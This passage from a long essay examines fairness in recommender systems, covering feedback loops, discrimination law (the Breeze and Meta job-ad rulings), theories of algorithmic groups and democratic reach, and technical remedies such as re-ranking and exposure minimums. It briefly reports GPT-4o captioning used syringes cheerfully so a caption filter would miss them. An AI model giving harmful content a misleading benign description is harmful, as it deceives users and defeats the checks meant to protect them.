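times its original value. That is 84% for 10 points per round and 98% for 100. But if developers keep only the new points closest to some target, the variance shrinks to zero even though they never delete anything. The decline is just slower. The invented music service behaved in a similar way at a power of 1.2, where keeping old plays delayed the minority's decline without preventing it.

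This kind of selection is realistic because developers filter synthetic data for quality. A hospital that checks synthetic patient records against its own patients may reject accurate records of people it rarely treats. Qiao and colleagues tested selection on three collections of images, giving each of ten parties a skewed sample of real images to compare synthetic images with. Keeping the synthetic images closest to the centre of such a sample produced less variety than random selection on one collection and more on the other two. Combining information from all ten parties produced the most variety on all three.

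### Generative models inside recommenders

Recommenders increasingly use generative models to rewrite searches, caption images and describe items, often where users can't see it. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, by Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest (2025), describes how this can harm people with less common identities or needs.

A system can replace an identity with a more common one, for example by recommending gay pride shirts to someone who searched for bisexual pride outfits. It can also drop a detail that the user included on purpose. Herlihy and colleagues asked GPT-4o to suggest searches related to "outfits for women 50+" and told it not to mention personal characteristics. It suggested searches such as "classic wardrobe staples for timeless style", which left out the age. The instruction was meant to prevent offence, but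 it made the suggestions less useful to the people it was supposed to protect.

When a user has a rare combination of preferences, a conventional recommender might return few results or poor ones. A generative model may instead recommend an item that doesn't exist or silently drop one of the user's requirements. It may also fill in missing details with a stereotype, as when GPT-4o recommended men's clothes to a 25-year-old stock trader whose gender wasn't specified.

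Herlihy and colleagues also identify a harm they call sanitization, in which a model gives harmful content a cheerful description. When they asked for a positive tone, GPT-4o captioned a picture of used syringes with a call to keep communities clean and green. Without that instruction, it described the syringes accurately. A filter that reads only captions would miss the problem, so the picture could reach people the filter was supposed to protect.

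These examples come from a model that newer ones have since surpassed, and the paper doesn't measure how often such failures occur on Pinterest or elsewhere. But they suggest that a feedback loop could start even when there is enough demand. If a system drops "50+" from a search and the user clicks on a generic result, the click is recorded as interest in generic clothes, and the next model learns from it.

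## When a statistical disadvantage counts as discrimination

Step 4 of the argument is that the disadvantage recommenders cause is discriminatory. People often use that word for any unfair difference, but a legal claim of discrimination requires more than a gap between groups. A gap can also be unjust without being illegal.

### Direct, indirect and statistical discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as sex, ethnic origin or disability. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage compared with others, without sufficient justification. In Europe, a company can justify the practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The nearest US concepts are disparate treatment, which usually requires intent, and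 disparate impact. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell warn in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that the European and American concepts are not equivalent.

In statistical discrimination, a decision-maker who can't observe a characteristic relies on a trait that correlates with it. Orwat's *Risks of Discrimination through the Use of Algorithms* gives the example of using age as a stand-in for productivity. This practice may or may not be illegal. It may be direct discrimination if the stand-in is a protected trait, or indirect discrimination if the stand-in only correlates with one. Collaborative filtering works in a similar way, since it predicts what one person wants from the records of others.

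### "The model only reflects demand"

Companies can reply that their software only gives people what they want. This problem came up in 2023, when the Dutch dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could change its matching algorithm. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) explains that the app showed each user only a handful of profiles a day and favoured people who were likely to get a match. Because most users were light-skinned and Breeze believed that people often prefer partners of their own ethnicity, it suspected that the algorithm was showing dark-skinned people less often.

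The Institute, whose decisions are advisory, found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm had no data on users' ethnicity and no access to their photographs. It did find indirect discrimination, because Breeze was a business, and an app that works worse for dark-skinned people gives them less access to its service. Users themselves may still choose their dates by ethnicity. The Institute told Breeze to correct the effect, and said that doing so would not count as favouring dark-skinned users.

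This is weaker support for step 4 than it may seem, because the Institute accepted Breeze's assumptions without statistical evidence and did not decide whether Breeze could justify the effect. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a justification is possible. Finding people dates is plausibly a legitimate aim, and the algorithm probably produces more matches than random suggestions would. The hardest question is whether another feasible algorithm could achieve that aim with less harm to dark-skinned users.

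A 2025 decision about Facebook went further. Global Witness, a campaign group, had posted real job advertisements in several countries. Men saw 90.9% of the ads for jobs such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of the ads for jobs such as preschool teacher (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). The algorithm had learned from users' clicks. The Institute found prohibited indirect discrimination and said that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). France's rights watchdog also found indirect sex discrimination that October. Meta rejected that ruling (Reuters, 2025, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*).

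So a service cannot fully defend a disparity by saying that its system learned from demand. Clicks depend partly on what the system showed people, and a ranking can turn a small difference in demand into a large difference in exposure, as in the example of the six job applicants. Demand explains the small difference but not its enlargement, which results from a rule the service's designers chose.

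A company can also judge demand correctly and still be wrong to act on it. The director of Feryn, a Belgian firm, said publicly that it would not hire immigrants as fitters because customers did not want them in their homes. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice treated this as direct discrimination. But leaving a Frisian writer's posts out of recommendations to people who can't read Frisian does not wrong the writer.

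### Four possible claims

The table applies the four requirements of indirect discrimination to four people or groups. The last column gives the company's most likely defence.

| | Protected trait | Compared with | Disadvantage to prove | Possible justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener with rare taste | None | Listeners with common tastes | Worse recommendations | None needed |
| Women musicians | Sex | Men whose music has similar appeal | Less exposure | Listeners prefer other music |
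| Disabled creator | Disability | Similar creators without a disability | Fewer recommendations | Viewers are less interested |
| Speakers of a small language | Possibly ethnic origin | Speakers of a larger language | Worse service or less exposure | Few readers and little data |

The rare-taste claim normally fails at the first requirement because taste in music is not a protected trait, though a lute listener may still have a good complaint about the service. The claim is stronger if the taste is common in an ethnic group. A music service that works badly for people who listen to Kurdish songs might disadvantage Kurds, and the Institute's reasoning about access in the Breeze case would then apply. A listener who isn't Kurdish might also be able to complain. In 2015 the Court of Justice allowed a shopkeeper who was not Roma to challenge an electricity company that had put its meters out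 of reach in a mainly Roma district.

Women musicians have a protected trait, so their claim depends on which groups are compared and whether the disadvantage is justified. Suppose a playlist's editors consider 100 men and 100 women. 80 of the men play rock and 20 play folk, while 20 of the women play rock and 80 play folk. The editors choose half of the rock musicians and a tenth of the folk musicians. The playlist then includes 42 men and 18 women, although women do as well as men within each genre.

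Wachter and her two co-authors propose a measure for such cases, conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people who lose out with its share of those who gain, after sorting everyone by a relevant factor. In this example, the gap disappears if the factor is genre. But that rules out discrimination only if there is a good reason for folk to get so few places. If folk has plenty of listeners, the preference for rock may itself be the indirectly discriminatory practice.

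If women get less exposure than men whose music has the same appeal, the service would have to show that its ranking is necessary. That would be difficult if another ranking gave women more exposure and served listeners equally well. However, the EU directive on sex discrimination in services might not apply, because it exempts the content of media and advertising. It is unclear how courts would apply that exemption to a recommender.

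A disabled creator's discrimination claim depends heavily on why few people see their videos. TikTok's past limits on disabled users' reach are the clearest example of direct discrimination among these cases, because the rule singled people out by disability. TikTok said it wanted to protect them from bullying, but that motive doesn't change how the rule treated them. If the cause is a model that predicts low interest in the videos, the creator would have to show that the model particularly disadvantages disabled people, and the platform could then try to justify using it. EU directives ban disability discrimination in work but not in services generally, so the claim may also depend on national law, or on whether posting videos counts as the creator's occupation.

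The EU's equality directives do not list language as a protected trait, so speakers of a small language would have to argue that the practice disadvantages an ethnic group. Schirmer and colleagues cite research that found unequal recommendation quality across languages. A platform could reasonably say that it has little data on a small language and that few people can read it. Those facts would justify low total reach for posts in that language, but not failing to show them to the people who can read them.

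These categories may not protect someone who faces several barriers at once. In *Parris*, a case about a pension rule, the Court of Justice refused to recognize a combined category of age and sexual orientation where it had found no discrimination on either ground alone. By that reasoning, a claim might fail against a recommender that disadvantaged disabled women but not women or disabled people in general.

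### Groups that only the software recognizes

Recommenders can also disadvantage people who share no protected trait. EU law would not normally cover someone who is charged more because of their web browser, as *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) points out. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, argues that the law should protect such "algorithmic groups". These include groups that are easy to describe, such as dog owners and video gamers, as well as people who share a pattern of clicks or mouse movements that has no name.

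Wachter concedes that these groups do not fit the usual reasons for protection. They have no history of oppression, most people don't regard them as social groups, and their membership may change from one day to the next. It may also be impossible to say which group receives better treatment. Wachter argues instead from the purpose of anti-discrimination law, which on this view is to protect people's ability to plan their lives and gain access to goods such as education, work and credit. A person can't plan around a criterion they don't know about, can't understand or can't change. Such a criterion is therefore "artificially immutable", and restricts a person's life much as a decision based on an inborn trait would.

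This fits some providers better than it fits most users. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, note that professional creators' incomes depend largely on views and followers, which depend on the recommender. A creator whose income halves because a model has moved them into an unnamed cluster has lost some control over their working life, which is a far more serious loss than a lute listener's bad playlist.

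One objection to Wachter's theory is that it covers too much. Wachter proposes that decisions about important goods should rest only on characteristics within a person's control, with exceptions such as genuine job requirements. But singers don't fully control their voices, and listeners may still prefer some voices to others. Nearly every prediction also sorts people into groups, so under a broad ban any unfavourable prediction could be called discrimination.

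Others object that discrimination is a distinct wrong. The philosopher Sophia Moreau, whose work Wachter discusses, holds that mistreating a random collection of people can be wrong without being discrimination. Another philosopher, Benjamin Eidelson, doubts that a group must be socially significant for its mistreatment to count as discrimination, and points to a US law against genetic discrimination that protects people with no shared history of stigma. That law is a good precedent for protecting new groups, but it only bars employers and health insurers from using one kind of information in certain decisions. A similarly narrow rule for creators' incomes seems easier to defend than general protection for every cluster a recommender finds.

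### Why people rarely know

Discrimination by a recommender is hard to notice because there is no insult or rejection letter. Creators can't see how similar people from other groups fare, and users have little idea what a similar person of another ethnicity was shown. Wachter and colleagues argue that victims have traditionally relied on signs such as openly prejudiced behaviour to recognise discrimination, and that algorithms give no equivalent signal.

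Chance variation in views makes a penalty even harder to detect. Suppose the standard deviation of views per post equals the average. A researcher would need about 390 posts from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in reach at the usual standard of statistical significance. A single creator can't tell whether a bad month is due to a penalty or to chance.

For this reason, Orwat recommends that equality bodies act on behalf of the people affected. They can often gather evidence from outcomes without inspecting the software, much as Global Witness did. Breeze suspected a problem because users complained in a survey about a lack of ethnic diversity and because it checked its own app. A suspicion can also be wrong. When a dark-skinned student alleged that exam-monitoring software had failed to recognize her face properly, her university in Amsterdam proved that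 the software had not disadvantaged her.

Even good statistics may not settle a European discrimination case because, according to Wachter and her co-authors, judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disparity must be and which evidence counts. This lets courts consider the circumstances, but it leaves engineers without a fixed legal threshold to program into a recommender.

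### Europe's duty to assess risks, and the US retreat

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, partly avoids the need for a victim to come forward. It requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess every year whether their services threaten fundamental rights. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to the risks, take reasonable steps to reduce them and undergo independent audits. These rights include the one to non-discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination based on language and disability as well as sex and ethnic origin. A platform may therefore have to examine harm to speakers of a small language even if no individual could win a claim.

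But the Act leaves the first assessment to the company, sets no limit on unequal exposure and gives no creator a right to a certain reach. Breeze, with about 30,000 monthly users, would be far too small for the duty to apply.

People can use other parts of the Act in court. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep a chronological feed as their default (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, calls the case an important early example of private enforcement. The ruling concerned users' control over their feeds, so it did not test the duty to assess discrimination.

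The US government has gone the other way. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close complaints based only on disparate impact, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal funds. An earlier settlement with the department had required Facebook to develop a new system for delivering housing advertisements.

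Private lawsuits remained possible because an executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognized such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. But private claimants usually lack the data and money that a federal agency has. These laws also cover areas such as jobs and housing, and even before 2025 they offered little to a musician who wanted more exposure.

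### Proportionate burdens

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that lists of protected traits can't explain why discrimination is wrong. On this view, it is wrong because it imposes unreasonable burdens on people for having some characteristic, whether or not it is listed. The distinctive wrong of discrimination comes from rejection in many places, not from one biased employer, because an applicant rejected by one employer can go elsewhere. Rejection in many places is also the danger when several platforms share a model.

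Hinsch separates the fairness of a procedure from the justice of its results. A fair procedure makes predictions that are equally reliable for each group. Suppose a service considers 100 songs by men and 100 by women and promotes those it predicts listeners will like.

| | Songs by men | Songs by women |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted | 50 | 20 |
| Promoted songs that listeners like | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
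| Held back | 50 | 80 |
| Held-back songs that listeners would have liked | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| Share of all likeable songs that the service promotes | 80% | 50% |

The procedure passes Hinsch's test because its predictions are equally reliable for women and men. Yet a woman with a likeable song has a 50% chance of promotion, compared with 80% for a man, because listeners would like 50 of the men's songs but only 32 of the women's. Many researchers treat both comparisons as valid measures of fairness that usually can't be satisfied together. Hinsch replies that the service doesn't know in advance which songs listeners will like, so it should be judged on the predictions it can make.

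Hinsch's test depends on good evidence of what listeners like. If past exposure or prejudice lowered the women's figure, the predictions could be equally reliable and still perpetuate the injustice. Hinsch allows for this complaint but treats it as a matter of distributive justice, under which burdens must be proportionate, including for the people they hurt most, and must fit a just overall distribution. The same fall in plays may hurt a musician who lives on royalties far more than one with a salaried job. Hinsch offers no formula for when a burden is too great, and leaves that to common sense and a fair political process.

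### Is anyone owed an audience?

Brown (2026), in *Democracy Needs Reach*, makes a different argument, which applies only to political speech. Democratic equality requires more than equal votes, because wealth and other advantages, including reach on social media, let some people influence far more voters than others. Brown cites research finding that the top 1% of Twitter users got more attention than all other users combined.

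Under Brown's standard, two people should have the same chance of being heard if they are equally keen to share their political views and an audience would be equally willing to hear them. Platforms can't observe this willingness directly, so Brown proposes giving speakers with low reach the benefit of the doubt and guaranteeing them a minimum number of views. This risks promoting people whom nobody wants to hear, but Brown considers it worse to ignore people who have never had a fair chance.

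The argument doesn't depend on a protected trait, so it could help a disabled campaigner or someone writing about politics in a small language, and neither would have to prove discrimination. It would equally help a wealthy eccentric with few followers. It does little for the lute player, because Brown accepts that a small audience is enough for most purposes other than politics. Political speakers compete, so one side's much larger audience reduces the other's influence.

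The opposing view is that free speech gives people a right to speak but no right to an audience. Brown describes a street preacher whom passers-by ignore, and agrees that they have not taken away her freedom. Two philosophers Brown discusses, both named Andrew Cohen, add that a platform's owners have strong rights to decide whom to admit and that excluded speakers can go elsewhere. Brown replies that large platforms now serve as town squares, and that a blog nobody visits is a poor substitute. Brown also argues that a guaranteed minimum would not override listeners' choices, because users could still scroll past or block what they did not want.

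That reply understates the effect on other speakers. A feed has a limited number of places near the top, so guaranteeing views to one speaker displaces another whom the user might have preferred. This is a strong objection to a universal right to reach, but a much weaker one to a claim of discrimination. An employer owes no particular applicant a job, yet may not reject one because of her race. Similarly, a platform can owe a disabled creator no audience and still wrong them by hiding their videos because they are disabled.

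## Remedies and what they cost

Engineers can try to make a recommender fairer by changing its training data, changing the training objective, re-ranking its output, or guaranteeing each provider minimum exposure. Most published methods promote unpopular items, because every dataset shows how popular an item is and few describe who made it. These methods help marginalized creators only if such creators are much more common in the long tail than among popular items.

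Moving exposure from popular artists to obscure ones can do almost nothing for women as a group, even when obscure artists gain a lot. In one of the Last.fm collections that Shakespeare and colleagues studied, women were 17% to 18% of the artists but 13% of the most-played fifth, which makes them about 19% of the rest. Suppose a service takes 10 percentage points of exposure evenly from the top fifth and spreads it evenly over the others. Women's share of all exposure rises by 10% × (19% − 13%), or 0.6 percentage points.

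### Changing the training data

Raj, Prateek and colleagues (2026), in *When Popularity Fails*, add a synthetic history to the system's description of each user. They sample it from the user's real history, favouring rare items and adjusting for each item group's share of the catalogue. A further training step removes information about groups from the model. These are their results on the MovieLens film ratings.

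| | Standard model | Rare films favoured | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG, all films | 0.0298 | 0.0373 | 0.0388 |
| nDCG, long-tail films | 0.0116 | 0.0160 | 0.0197 |
| Score for balance between groups | 0.342 | 0.330 | 0.689 |

Favouring rare films made recommendations of those films more accurate but slightly worsened the balance between groups. The full method improved both. But the "demographic" groups are 18 film genres, because MovieLens has no data on who made the films. The method may help genres such as westerns and film noir, but these results don't show whether it helps marginalized people.

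The printed formula also puts small groups at a disadvantage. A film with d ratings gets a weight of (1/d)^(w/τ), where w is larger for smaller groups and τ is a constant. Since 1/d is below 1, a larger w makes the weight smaller. With τ = 1 and the paper's setting for correction strength, a film with ten ratings gets a weight of 0.1 if its genre fills half the catalogue, and 0.00001 if its genre fills a tenth. Either the code uses a different formula, or the better balance came from another part of the method.

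*Give the Long-tail More SPACE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for recommending places to visit that adds virtual visitors to the data for the least-visited 80% of venues. The researchers group real users by when and where they travel, give each venue a quota of virtual visitors based on its capacity, and generate visitors who resemble a suitable group. They tested the method with five recommenders on check-ins from New York, Tokyo and California. In the most successful of the 15 combinations of recommender and location, the share of top-ten lists containing the place a person visited next rose from 36% to 61%, and coverage of long-tail venues rose from 31% to 47%. In the other 14, the change in accuracy ranged from a 2% fall to a 22% rise.

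This is good evidence that a recommender can help unpopular venues without making recommendations worse. But the data do not record who owns the venues. The long tail is defined by popularity, so it includes a quiet branch of a coffee chain but not a busy restaurant run by refugees.

### Changing the objective or the scores

Engineers can also penalize unequal exposure during training, much as worst-group training penalizes poor service to the worst-off users. *Fair Community Detection and Structure Learning in Heterogeneous Graphical Models* (2021) tests a training method of this general kind on Last.fm artists whose gender is known. The method had a strong effect on gender balance, and the results suggest that it can preserve recommendation quality. Balancing artists by gender is closer to the original problem than balancing genres, though it covers only one trait.

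Training methods require engineers to retrain the whole model whenever they change the fairness target. Li, Cheng and colleagues instead leave the trained recommender unchanged and train a small additional network that raises or lowers its scores. They compared this with other approaches on beauty products, films and television, and beer. The table gives the Gini index of exposure, where lower is more equal, followed by the change in nDCG.

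| Method | What it changes | Beauty | Films and TV | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| SDRO | Training objective | 0.63 (−7%) | 0.66 (−12%) | 0.86 (−16%) |
| CPFair | Ranking | 0.64 (−7%) | 0.65 (−17%) | 0.87 (−21%) |
| FairRec | Ranking, with a guaranteed minimum | 0.69 (−15%) | 0.69 (−7%) | Timed out |
| Li, Cheng and colleagues' method | Scores | 0.63 (−6%) | 0.64 (−6%) | 0.85 (−13%) |

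The additional network does best here, but the researchers call its accuracy loss negligible, which is hard to accept when the loss reaches 13%. Exposure also remained very unequal, especially for beer. The researchers grouped the providers, which are brands and breweries, by past exposure, so a multinational's neglected brand gets the same help as a struggling family firm.

### Moving men down the list

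For *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) first interviewed nine musicians, seven men and two women. The musicians mostly opposed steering listeners towards particular genres, but all agreed that platforms should promote women. One wanted an even split between women and men, while another preferred a gradual change because listeners might otherwise dislike the recommendations and leave. Nine people are too few to represent musicians in general, and Ferraro and Bauer later noted that a separate set of interviews only partly supported the finding.

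The researchers then tested a common form of matrix factorization on a large Last.fm dataset. Women made up 25.4% of the recommended artists, almost the same as their 25.3% share of users' listening. Yet on average 6.8 artists came before the first woman in a list, compared with 0.6 before the first man. When recommendations were random, 3.3 artists came before the first woman, so women's smaller numbers explain only about half of the first woman's low position. Listeners who play almost only men may account for some of the rest.

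Their remedy moves men down the list by adding a fixed number to each man's position and sorting by the new numbers, with women first in ties. Suppose a service recommends ten songs, A to J, and women made E, H and J. If the fixed number is 3, A goes from 1 to 4, B from 2 to 5 and C from 3 to 6, while E stays at 5. A therefore remains first, followed by E, B and C.

| Position | Original | Men down 3 | Men down 5 |
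|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | **E** |
| 2 | B | **E** | A |
| 3 | C | B | B |
| 4 | D | C | **H** |
| 5 | **E** | D | C |
| 6 | F | **H** | D |
| 7 | G | F | **J** |
| 8 | **H** | **J** | F |
| 9 | I | G | G |
| 10 | **J** | I | I |

The effect on accuracy depends on what the listener likes.

| | Original | Men down 3 | Men down 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of exposure | 22% | 29% | 39% |
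| nDCG for a listener who likes A, B and C | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| nDCG for a listener who likes A, C and E | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Moving men down three places brings women's exposure close to their 30% share of the songs. It makes one listener's list somewhat less accurate and improves the other's. Most of the gain goes to E, the woman who was already highest. Her exposure rises from 0.39 to 0.63, while J's rises only from 0.29 to 0.32. The rule targets a marginalized group directly, but it also moves down men who are marginalized for other reasons, such as race or disability.

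To study the long-term effect, Ferraro and colleagues simulated 20 rounds in which users played all ten recommended artists and the system then retrained on the new data. Larger shifts in the ranking gave women more balanced exposure sooner. Users played more women than before, and the recommender eventually learned from this, according to *Break the Loop*, Universitat Pompeu Fabra's summary of the study. So re-ranking could make a feedback loop work in women's favor. But because the simulated users played every recommended artist, the simulation couldn't test the musician's worry that real listeners might leave.

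### Guaranteeing a minimum

A guaranteed minimum of exposure applies to anyone below a threshold and requires no information about who they are. For political speech, Brown gives the example of guaranteeing 500 views to each of a user's political posts, up to ten posts a week. The platform would show the posts to people likely to be interested in the subject or place. It would verify that nobody held multiple accounts, and the weekly limit would remove the incentive to flood the site with posts.

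Guaranteed views can take up much of a feed. Suppose a platform has a million users who each see 1,000 posts a week, for a billion views. If one user in ten claimed a guaranteed 5,000 views that week, the guarantee would take up half of everything people see. A smaller guarantee would take up less of the feed but do less for people with little reach.

Brown also considers giving extra reach to groups such as women, and sees three problems. People could lie about their identity, platforms would have to collect sensitive information to stop them, and some countries might prohibit treating groups differently. A universal minimum avoids all three problems, but it also helps many people who are merely unpopular.

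### Which users pay

Users lose little from fairness to items when their tastes differ. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, measure each user's benefit as a share of the most the system could give that user, and each item's benefit as a share of what it would get if the system showed it to everyone. They then make the worst-off item as well off as possible and measure the benefit left to the worst-off user.

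Suppose a service shows each listener one of two songs, and listeners have a 90% chance of playing their favourite and a 10% chance of playing the other.

| Listeners who prefer song A | Benefit to the worst-off listener |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 100% | 56% |

When listeners are evenly split between songs A and B, everyone gets their favourite and both songs do well. When 80% prefer A, the service has to show B to about 22% of A's fans. B's fans still always get B, so the whole loss falls on the majority. When everyone prefers A, the service has to show B half the time. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, for two groups with opposite preferences over any number of items, the loss to users grows as the larger group's share grows.

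The burden of a fairness rule can fall on different people when the system doesn't know what someone likes. The system may assume a new user has average taste, which makes their preferences look weak. For example, it might predict that a regular listener has a 90% chance of playing A and a 10% chance of playing B, but put a newcomer at 60% and 40%. Showing B instead of A would then lose 0.8 expected plays for the regular and only 0.2 for the newcomer. A fairness rule would therefore show B to the newcomer, who may like A just as much as the regular does.

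Greenwood and colleagues tested their ideas with a prototype that recommends new scientific preprints on arXiv. On average, more than 47% of papers had less than a 0.0001% chance of reaching any reader, even when there were as many readers as papers. Fairness to papers worsened recommendations more in groups of readers with similar interests. Readers with little data got poor recommendations, but the fairness rule did not make these worse on average, so it could harm newcomers but won't necessarily do so.

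Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, found that MovieLens and Last.fm users with short records tended to stop benefiting from more varied recommendations sooner than others did, which is another reason to monitor these users. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers compared ordinary recommenders that happened to differ in variety and did not apply a fairness rule. If marginalized people use a service less, a remedy for marginalized musicians could harm marginalized listeners most.

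When people have to travel to a recommended place, an unsuitable recommendation inconveniences some more than others. Zhang and colleagues point out that a car owner can easily make a detour to a little-known venue, while a tourist who depends on buses may lose much of the day.

Recommending less popular items to everyone can also move recommendations away from what users want. Schirmer and colleagues found that, on three of four datasets, their starting recommender was already too niche for its users overall. They identified a pattern inside the model that separates histories of popular items from histories of niche ones, and used it to make each user's recommendations more or less popular as needed. This reduced the mismatch with users' histories by 4% to 16%. Steering all users equally away from popular items increased it by 143% on Tokyo check-ins and 106% on the smaller of two MovieLens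 datasets.

The individual adjustment could help any listener with unusual tastes. But the average popularity of recommendations hardly changed, so obscure providers wouldn't necessarily get more exposure overall.

### Equality that helps nobody

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object that many fairness methods close the gap between groups partly by making the better-served group worse off, even when this doesn't help the other group. They call this levelling down.

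In the music results from Daniil and colleagues, one algorithm scored 0.448 for niche listeners and 0.594 for listeners who preferred hits, while another scored 0.307 and 0.282. An engineer told only to minimize the gap between the groups would choose the second algorithm and give both groups worse recommendations. Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead set a minimum acceptable level for every group. With a minimum of 0.4, the engineer would have to choose the first algorithm.

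One reply is that the objection applies much less to exposure than to accuracy. If a man's song moves down a place, another song moves up, so somebody gains. The added exposure can still be wasted if listeners skip the song that moved up, but that is a tradeoff between listeners and musicians rather than a loss that helps nobody.

Another reply applies to goods that people compete for. Brown discusses limiting the reach of the most prominent political speakers, which could increase other people's relative influence even if they gained no views. Brown does not argue for this limit, which could also suppress a video of police brutality that deserves a huge audience.

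Some egalitarians would also say that a service can wrong people by treating them as second-class, and that ending this has value even if nobody's recommendations improve. Mittelstadt and colleagues take such arguments seriously, but think levelling down can itself stigmatize people and weaken solidarity between groups. They also argue that fairness researchers rarely measure what they would need to in order to justify levelling down.

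I find no comparable reason to ignore the gap once everyone has reached the minimum.

 A minimum of 0.4 would be satisfied by scores of 0.41 and 0.95, and someone still has to choose the number.

### Working without demographic labels

A rule that promotes a group requires data on who belongs to it, and most datasets lack this information. Utrecht University's *Music recommendation algorithms are unfair to female artists* calls the lack of gender data beyond women and men a "massive obstacle". Ferraro and colleagues' rule, for instance, has no category for non-binary musicians.

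Guessing the missing labels creates new errors. Suppose a service with 200 women and 800 men ranks women higher, using software that guesses gender correctly for 90% of each group. The software labels 180 women and 80 men as women, so 31% of the people moved up are men, while the other 20 women are moved down. Those 20 may have names or styles that are more common among men, so the rule could fail atypical members of the group it is meant to help. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021), Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson examined such errors and advised against using inferred labels for fair ranking unless the labels are extremely accurate. Even accurate guesses can expose something a person has chosen to keep private, such as their sexual orientation.

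Some alternatives don't require labels. Engineers can train the system to do better for the users it serves worst, guarantee every user a minimum quality of service, or use outlier detection to find people whose recommendations should be checked. Treviranus has proposed limiting how often similar data points can repeat, which trims the centre of the distribution. Rare records then count for more in training, and users who resemble the majority have less of an advantage.

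In the earlier example with 60 pop listeners, 30 rock listeners and 10 lute listeners, a limit of ten identical records would leave ten of each. The data would no longer lead the model to favour pop. But if the model could store only two patterns, it would still fail to represent one group, possibly the lute listeners again. Trimming also discards information that a minority may need. When Ungruh and colleagues removed all adults' data, one algorithm's accuracy for children fell by more than 80%.

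Like the other methods that don't use labels, trimming helps people whose data are unusual. A disabled user with uncommon needs or a wealthy jazz collector may benefit, but a marginalized person with typical tastes gains nothing.

### What platforms have deployed

LinkedIn's engineers reported in 2019 that correcting for gender in the company's recruitment search nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results in a live test, without harming business measures. LinkedIn then introduced the correction for all users of its recruiter tool. The later audit by Behzad and colleagues still found disparities, even though the correction had met the company's own target.

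Meta's system for housing ads compares the sex and estimated race or ethnicity of the people who have seen an ad with those of everyone eligible to see it, then adjusts delivery to reduce the difference. Meta's settlement with the US government required it to keep that difference to 10% or less by the end of 2023 for 91.7% of covered housing ads by sex, and for 81% by estimated race or ethnicity. These targets concern who sees an ad, not which creators get exposure.

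There is less evidence about creators from live systems. Schirmer and colleagues tested their method offline on public data, although most of them worked at Amazon Music. The Netflix experiment involved real subscribers, but its engineers were improving predictions, not correcting for any group.
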